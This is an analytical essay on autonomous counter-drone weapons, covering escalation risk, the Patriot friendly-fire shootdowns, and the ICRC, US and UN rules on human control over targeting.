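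According to the Sasakawa account, RAND also judged escalation least likely where people make the decisions and most of what the enemy can hit is machines, and most likely where machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. An automatic interceptor used against Shahed drones falls between the two, because a machine makes the decision and the target is another machine. The risk of escalation rises whenever an aircraft with people on board enters the area.

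A single game can show that a course of events is possible, but not how likely it is. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying how much AI the rival power had. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. This is evidence against the idea that leaders act more rashly merely because their rival has automated. The trial provides little evidence about accidents, because it varied only what players believed about their rival.

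Keating took part in a more recent game, run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. His team played Chinese military leaders who could switch on an AI system to coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. The system had been 95% accurate in tests. The team turned it on but required a person to approve each shot. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned, fired on a US ship and killed people on board, which brought the two countries close to war.

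The organisers scripted the malfunction, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' choices are more informative. Every group kept human approval however dangerous the crisis became, despite assurances that the system was reliable. But the players were in a conference room, and real commanders with missiles on the way might choose differently.

### What a lost drone is worth

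The opposing case starts from the fact that shooting down a drone kills nobody on board. Lin-Greenberg tested how much this matters with 28 participants who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a US response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The scenarios were identical except that the aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a plane with four crew for the other three.

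All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the crew made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that random assignment put exactly those three in the crewed version. Seven teams are still very few, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated drone losses could eventually provoke a harsher reply.

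In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

These results are about remotely piloted drones, and Lin-Greenberg says greater autonomy leaves many questions open (Dizikes, 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). He shares part of Simmons-Edler and colleagues' fear, saying that drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders will use force, but that the confrontations have mostly not escalated.

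Drones could make war more or less likely, depending on whether they reduce each incident's chance of escalating by a larger factor than they increase the number of incidents. Suppose two rivals have 10 incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 10% chance of escalating, which gives one escalation a year on average. If drones cut the chance to 2% but raise the number of incidents to 30, the average falls to 0.6. At 60 incidents, it rises to 1.2. Nobody seems to have measured either effect well enough to settle this.

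The short range of interceptor drones is another reason to worry less about escalation. A drone built to fly a few dozen kilometres and ram a Shahed cannot bomb the enemy's capital, whatever its software does. Range is less reassuring for Ukraine's new jet-powered interceptor, which can also attack targets on the ground, and offers no reassurance for a network that also controls long-range missiles.

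Good defence can give leaders more time to decide how to respond. If interceptors stop an attack, fewer citizens die and the government has less reason to retaliate immediately. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes a related point about nuclear weapons, that software which recognises a launch sooner could give leaders longer to think. He also expects militaries to resist handing control to machines, because they want to decide for themselves when a conflict escalates. But he also sets out the opposite case, that countries afraid of losing a fast conventional war might adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching as soon as they detect an attack. He thinks there is too little evidence to choose between these arguments.

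### Iran, Poland and Romania

Ukraine is a poor test of whether automated defence makes escalation faster, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war when they began to automate. Incidents between countries that are not at war with each other are more useful evidence.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said he stopped a retaliatory strike on three sites ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He thought that was disproportionate to the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg quotes him as saying that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States replied with a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise concluded that the incident did not start a war because the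 aircraft was a drone.

The case barely supports the opposing view. The US reply to the loss of a drone came within ten minutes of killing perhaps 150 people. The president stopped it because he had most of a day to think and could change his mind. An automatic reply would have allowed neither the time nor the change of mind. If an Iranian commander's account is right, people on the Iranian side also showed restraint by choosing not to hit a nearby US aircraft with about 35 people on board.

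On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland over roughly seven hours. Polish and Dutch fighter pilots shot down a few of them. Poland called for consultations with its NATO allies, and the alliance strengthened its air patrols in the east, but nobody attacked the drones' launch sites.

Romania held back for longer. It passed a law in 2025 allowing its forces to shoot down drones, but first used it on 24 July 2026. Surveillance systems detected a target at 9:39 that morning. Two Italian and two Romanian fighter jets took off to follow it, and a Romanian F-16 shot it down at 11:02, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Romania shoots down drone in its airspace for first time*. The president said the pilot could fire because the area below was uninhabited. The shot came 83 minutes after detection, and people spent part of that time checking where the wreckage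 would land. Romanian pilots shot down two more drones over the next two days, the last of them over the country's territorial waters (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romanian Air Force shoots down three drones in three consecutive days*).

Romania then summoned Russia's ambassador and expelled a diplomat. Russia denied ever sending combat drones to Romania and said the expulsion would "not go unanswered", according to ABC News' *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions* (2026). The denial may have helped to limit escalation, since Russia could hardly retaliate for the loss of a drone it said it had not sent. Romania's chief of defence staff said the first shootdown did not change the assessment of the risks to the country, Romaniapress (2026) reported.

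| Incident | Shot down | Crew on board | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, October 2015 | Russian drone | No | No visible retaliation |
| Turkey, November 2015 | Russian jet | Yes | Russian airstrikes in Syria |
| Iran, June 2019 | US Navy drone | No | Strike cancelled, then a cyberattack |
| Poland, September 2025 | A few Russian drones | No | NATO consultations and more patrols |
| Romania, July 2026 | Three Russian drones | No | Ambassador summoned, diplomat expelled |

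Romania's change of policy also supports the idea that good defence calms a crisis. In May 2026 a drone that nobody had stopped hit an apartment block in Galati and injured a mother and child. Radu Tudor, a Romanian military analyst, told the Associated Press that this may have been the "psychological trigger" for shooting drones down, and that NATO had probably avoided doing so earlier because it feared escalation. Romania's position seems to have hardened more after this strike than Russia's did after the three interceptions.

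The cases in Poland, Romania and Iran are good evidence that countries tolerate losing drones. But people made the decision to fire in the first two, and apparently in Iran as well, so the cases offer almost no evidence about what happens when a machine decides to shoot.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, which is designed to destroy both aircraft and missiles, provides the clearest evidence on that point. US forces took 40 batteries to the Iraq war in 2003, and allies brought another 22, according to MIT Technology Review. On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber, killing both crew members. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* names them as Kevin Main and David Williams. In early April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and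 killed its pilot, Nathan White.

Patriot's software tracked and classified the aircraft, and crews relied heavily on the result. The crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether a dot on the screen was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). People also seem to have been involved in the second shootdown, which the AI Incident Database lists as a misclassification followed by "approval to fire".

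US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, which should have identified the aircraft as friendly, and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. In a 2003 briefing, the Army was more critical of the weapon. It recommended operating Patriot manually and said earlier tests had shown that the system positively identified too few aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

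The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a "substantial success" against Iraqi missiles but called its operating protocol "largely automatic". SpaceNews reported that the board concluded the system had too much autonomy and crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also found that Patriot's identification systems performed poorly and that it could not combine its own radar data with data from other sensors. It said neither problem was "exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

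These findings can all be true. A broken transponder removed the easiest way to recognise the Tornado, the other means of identification were weak, and the crew, with a minute to decide, had little reason to doubt what the screen showed.

A third incident most resembles a small flash war. A Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, and the fighter bombed a radar in response to the apparent threat, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The exchange ended there. Both sides belonged to the same armed forces, and the radar had no automatic way to return fire.

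In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived, and US Central Command did not attribute the mistake to automatic fire. In the same war, a US strike killed at least 175 people at a school in the Iranian town of Minab, but it was an attack on a ground target, and Keating found it unclear whether AI had played any part.

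The victims' allies had no reason to retaliate in 2003, but a rival might have. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams that lost a crew chose strikes, so automated drone defence is most likely to start a war by shooting down an aircraft with people aboard. The risk is greatest near a border in peacetime, when nearly everything in the air is harmless. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, made a similar point about Iraq, telling the Los Angeles Times that almost any aircraft there had to be American or British.

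Even a very low error rate could be too high in such a place. An automatic system that tracks 500 crewed aircraft a day and wrongly fires on one in every 100,000 would fire on one every 200 days on average. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO pilots intercepted them without firing, a judgement that an automatic defence would have to get right every time.

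### Interception and retaliation

Automatic interception destroys an incoming weapon, while automatic retaliation attacks something else in reply, such as the launch site, the crew or a base. People sometimes blur the two. For example, the Pentagon's Emil Michael defended an autonomous "counterattack" against a hypersonic missile, by which he meant shooting the missile down.

In the escalation model above, interception keeps r close to zero as long as the system hits only incoming drones and missiles. Each retaliatory strike inflicts a new loss on the other side, often including casualties. If two countries both automated retaliation, they would create the loop that Scharre fears.

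Almost all the evidence from real weapons is about interception. Phalanx and Patriot both defend against airborne threats, and the Patriot deaths occurred when the system intercepted the wrong target. The flash-war argument is mostly about machines that respond to each other's attacks, and its evidence comes from wargames and stock markets.

The nearest real example of automatic retaliation is the Soviet Union's Perimeter nuclear system. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to strike. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment falsely reported a US missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction, partly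 because an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him.

Conventional drone defence could expand to include retaliation more gradually. Ukraine already rewards its units for hitting Russian drone crews, though people choose those targets. An army would automate retaliation without building any new weapon if it let the network that sends interceptors after a Shahed also send attack drones to the Shahed's launch site.

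## What counter-drone use does to rules on human control

The ICRC's proposed treaty would allow an autonomous air-defence network to attack a Shahed, within limits, but ban it from attacking the crew that launched the drone. Drone defence makes this split rule attractive, because states could keep their automatic defences and still agree never to let software pick people as targets. It also makes a single rule for all autonomous weapons harder to agree on. A treaty that required a person to check every target would outlaw the way ships use guns like Phalanx against missiles.

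### Where the ICRC draws the line

The ban would cover autonomous weapons "designed or used" to attack people directly. The ICRC argues that whoever switches on such a weapon can hardly judge in advance whether the people it finds will be lawful targets. A sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to aim it. An army that used these weapons in large numbers might also break the rule against denying quarter (fighting so as to leave no survivors), because the weapons could keep striking soldiers who were already wounded or surrendering.

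The ICRC would still let autonomous weapons attack objects, but only those that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and fighter jets. They could not attack a utility truck that soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians drive similar trucks. The ICRC also wants limits on how long a weapon stays active, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it can make. Where feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off.

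Weapons law already separates people from objects in this way. A 1997 treaty bans mines that a person sets off but not mines meant for vehicles, and the ban on lasers designed to blind people has not stopped armies from developing lasers to use against equipment. The ICRC thinks the laser ban succeeded because states agreed to it before any army had fielded the weapon. Mines were already in wide use, and some military powers won't give them up before their adversaries do. If ten drones really did hunt soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024, it may already be too late to ban autonomous weapons that target people before any army fields them.

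The ICRC reported in October 2025 that most autonomous weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, that many are fixed in place, and that nearly all have a human supervisor who can intervene. New rules would therefore mostly confirm what armies already do. The Zaporizhzhia strike nine months later did not fit the ICRC's description, since nobody supervised the drone and a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature.

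The ICRC's proposal focuses on people, but it would also restrict drone defence. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, and it names machine learning as a likely cause of such effects. SkyFall's interceptors use machine learning, but the ban would not cover them while a pilot picks the target, because they are then not autonomous weapons. It might cover a version that picked which Shaheds to attack. The ICRC worries most about software that keeps learning during an attack, so there would be a stronger case for allowing an interceptor whose software stayed fixed after testing.

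Existing law may also favour keeping the operator. The ICRC thinks the duty to take precautions may require an army to choose a weapon that lets a person step in to prevent civilian harm, if using one is feasible. It often is feasible against Shaheds, where picking a target takes one click.

### An exemption in Washington and a reported ban in Kyiv

US policy has long treated defence against machines more leniently, without forbidding attacks on people. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior Pentagon officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The January 2023 version exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon from this senior review:

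- weapons that attack equipment, under an operator's supervision, to protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle from an attack that leaves little time to react or threatens to saturate the defence;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations by attacking equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt too, which would cover something like the Kharkiv interceptor.

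The first exemption is based on the same two pressures that Ukrainian officials cite, time and numbers, but it covers less than it first appears to. Emil Michael's example of a laser that shoots down drones while the soldiers on a base sleep would qualify only if someone stayed awake to supervise it. A network of interceptors defending a whole city might not qualify at all, because a city is neither a base nor a vehicle. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that select people, but they would need senior approval.

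The directive may soon change. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the government had not published it by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reportedly weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons") (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report that relays The Washington Post. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions while keeping their basic structure.

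Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has separately tried to speed up drone defence, issuing a directive in October (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*) and a corrected version in November. The aim is to shorten the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster buying does not itself relax the review of autonomous weapons. But much supervised drone defence already falls outside that review, so faster buying could bring autonomy into service against drones well before the United States fields it against people.

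Ukraine's stated policy is that a human decides on every strike, whatever the target. In practice, it seems to treat drones and soldiers differently. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, prefers having humans supervise interceptors to having them approve each attack, while industry sources say that Ukraine forbids AI in the final stage of attacks on soldiers. If both accounts are right, Ukraine has adopted something like the ICRC's rule on its own, during a war and while short of soldiers. That would be good evidence that an army under great pressure can accept such a rule, but weaker evidence that it can enforce it, since TFL-1 modules reportedly steer drones into soldiers after the pilot loses control.

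### What survived from the UN draft

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement. Despite the word "lethal", the definition of LAWS in its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that armies use only to damage or destroy objects. An interceptor that chooses which Shahed drones to attack would therefore count. The draft also left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which could have let states exempt air defence later.

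One clause came close to the ICRC's position. Under it, states should, among other measures, keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects". Read literally, that rules out targeting people, since a soldier is not an object. But the clause's stated purpose was to protect civilians, and "should" is weaker than a ban. The British campaign group Article 36 had complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that an earlier version lacked a ban on anti-personnel weapons, and thought this unlikely to change soon.

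States adopted a final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, and it kept the broad definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates hours before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of doing", not on its purpose or main function. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them. In the same session, Turkey's delegate referred to a paragraph that keeps the definition open to future understandings, so at least part of the clause that might allow exclusions was also still in the text.

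In den Bosch also explained that, under the definition, planners who pick out a particular formation have chosen a specific group of targets. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. MaXon has said that its system could divide an incoming group of Shaheds among several interceptors. On this reading, the operator who marks that group has chosen the targets, whereas an order to attack any Shahed that enters a zone would leave the choice to the system. The distinction suits air defence because it lets software handle most of the response to a mass attack without the whole network counting as an autonomous weapon.

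It is less clear whether the clause on military objects survived. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) does not include it in its list of what states cut at the end. Yet a few days before the session, the ICRC (2026) was still asking for targets to be limited to military objectives by nature, and for a ban on targeting people. Either the clause was already missing from an earlier version, or the ICRC thought "military objects" was too loose, since it might include a civilian truck that soldiers had taken over.

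The text did lose other safeguards. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to ethics, predictability, reliability and weapon design. In den Bosch had already dropped a paragraph on the manufacture and transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

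The most important deletion here was a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, as reported in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post. This requirement makes sense for a drone searching a village, but it is impossible to meet when a gun has ten seconds to stop a missile. There is no public evidence that the United States and Russia objected for this reason, but any state with automatic guns on its ships could reasonably have done so. Limiting the requirement to targets that might be people would have removed that objection.

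The report still requires control and human judgement, though states disagree about how much. Turkey put on record that it does not read this as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a sailor supervising Phalanx meets the requirement, and so would an officer supervising drones that hunt soldiers, because the standard does not depend on the target.

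### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The next step was the CCW review conference in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority early in the week supported a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted it within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

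Løvold describes how delegates weakened the proposal on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft would have committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both phrases were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain. Jurist reported that the expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol.

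The dropped phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" describes the structure that a split rule needs, with a ban on some weapons and limits on the rest. Under the new mandate, anyone can still propose that structure, but a single state can block it.

Russia had given its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions in advance. He also said that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce the harm of war, and that human control matters but each state should decide what form it takes. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist. According to a Reuters report published in ThePrint earlier in the year, both countries considered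 existing law sufficient.

The view that existing law is enough is much more persuasive for counter-drone use than for attacks on people. Soldiers can surrender or be wounded, unlike a Shahed drone, and states disagree on what existing law then requires of a weapon that picks its own targets. The ICRC accepts that careful legal reviews under existing law should already lead to many of the limits it wants, but it argues for a treaty partly because states interpret that law differently.

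Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concluded that states serious about such rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty made elsewhere could include a ban on targeting people, but Russia and the United States would probably not join it.

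### Whether air defence has already lowered the standard

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, think diplomats have paid too little attention to air defence. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they studied 28 air-defence systems and argued that decades of automation had already changed what armies accept as human control, with little public debate. Operators who once worked the weapon now supervise a machine that performs most of the tasks. To control it meaningfully, they would need to understand how it selects targets, know what is happening around them and have time to question its choices. Bode and Watts found that operators often lack all three. They fear that such limited control will become the accepted standard for newer weapons.

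Their cases include the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and three airliners:

| Aircraft | Weapon | Deaths | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | US cruiser with the Aegis system | 290 | The crew took a climbing airliner for a diving fighter |
| Malaysia Airlines MH17, 2014 | Buk missile launcher in eastern Ukraine | 298 | The crew apparently mistook it for a military aircraft |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | Iranian Tor missile system | 176 | Iran blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without permission |

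A person decided to fire in each of these three cases, so they are not examples of an autonomous weapon selecting the wrong target. In 1988 the ship's computer recorded the airliner's climb correctly, but the crew misread the situation under stress. The cases do support the narrower point that having a human approve the attack did not save anyone, because the operators could not properly judge what they were approving.

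Bode and Watts's cases are weaker evidence that automation lowered the standard. Showing that would require a comparison with less automated defence, which also led to terrible mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet fighter pilot followed a Korean airliner and shot it down on orders from the ground, killing 269 people. Bode and Watts also chose incidents that ended in disaster, so their cases cannot show how often supervision works.

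The ICRC reports that armies have for years used close-in guns and active protection systems within limits on targets, places and times, with someone watching who can stop the weapons. It takes this as proof that armies can impose such limits, though it does not think the limits work equally well everywhere.

Phalanx seems acceptable mainly because it fires over empty sea at a narrow range of targets, and much less because a sailor could overrule it in the last few seconds. That makes it a poor model for weapons in more crowded places. If a treaty treated supervision as the thing that made Phalanx safe, an army could put a supervisor over drones hunting soldiers and claim to meet the same standard. The army could not make that argument if the treaty instead based the standard on the empty sea and the narrow range of targets.

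Drones make the ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons harder to meet, because they have brought air defence back to cities. The limits would confine these weapons to places without civilians, which is often possible for a ship at sea but not for air defences in Kyiv.

### A helicopter, a crowd and a drone pilot

The table shows how the ICRC's proposal and the US directive apply to software that selects its own target. The US column assumes that an operator supervises any weapon defending a base.

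| Target | ICRC proposal | US directive of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed over empty land | Allowed, with limits | No senior review if it threatens a base |
| Shahed over a city | Not allowed, as civilians are present | No senior review if it threatens a base |
| Crewed military helicopter | Allowed, with limits | Apparently the same as for a Shahed |
| Civilian truck that soldiers have taken over | Not allowed | Senior review |
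| Soldier on foot | Banned | Senior review |

As the helicopter shows, a rule that lets autonomous weapons target machines but not people can still allow them to kill people. The ICRC counts fighter jets and warships as objects, and would presumably count a military helicopter as one too. An autonomous weapon could therefore sink a ship with 200 sailors on board but not shoot one soldier. This looks perverse if the purpose is to reduce deaths, but the ICRC's legal reason is that a warship remains a military target from one minute to the next, whereas a soldier may stop being one by surrendering. The ICRC also has a separate ethical objection to machines that target people.

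States that cared more about deaths could allow autonomous attacks only on uncrewed targets. This rule would still permit nearly everything Ukraine needs against Shaheds. It would also reduce the risk of escalation, since countries tolerate losing drones far better than losing crews. But navies would resist it because they could no longer set ships' guns to fire automatically at crewed aircraft. The rule would also depend on software that can distinguish a drone from a helicopter at night.

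A drone over a crowd raises the opposite problem, because the target is plainly lawful but falling wreckage could kill people below. Suppose that shooting down a Shahed over a stadium would kill two people on average. In 20 seconds it will be about a kilometre away, over open ground, but there is a 10% chance that it will dive before then. If the dive would kill 10 people, waiting would lead to one death on average, fewer than the two from firing now, so the defender should wait. If the dive would kill 50, waiting would lead to five deaths on average, and the defender should fire at once.

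Software can do this calculation quickly if someone gives it the numbers, but those numbers may not account for a match that night. Romania's pilots had 83 minutes in July and fired only after checking what was below. A defender with one minute could instead mark a map each evening to show where interceptors may attack on their own and where they must wait for a person's approval. The ICRC's rule would not allow even this over a city. That is probably too strict, because the rule is meant to protect civilians, and in a mass attack the people under an interceptor may be in more danger if it does not fire.

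The drone pilot beside a launcher is the hardest case, because an army that mainly wants to kill the pilot may send a weapon that homes in on the launcher. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "used" to target people directly, so it might apply, but showing that it does would require proving what the commander intended.

Mine law offers a more practical test, based on what triggers the weapon. If detecting a launcher triggers the attack, the weapon is aimed at an object, even if the pilot dies. If the weapon attacks only once a person appears beside the launcher, a person has triggered it and the ban applies. This test would let an army kill some pilots by attacking their equipment, but it would not require determining anyone's intent.

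Investigators could sometimes check what triggers an attack, as some did by reading the list of target types on a Molniya's computer. A ban on any software able to recognise people would be easier to check but far too broad. YOLOv5, the free program that Molniyas reportedly run, comes ready to recognise 80 kinds of object, including people. A gun turret may also need to recognise people to hold its fire, and a software update can change whether detecting a person stops an attack or starts one.
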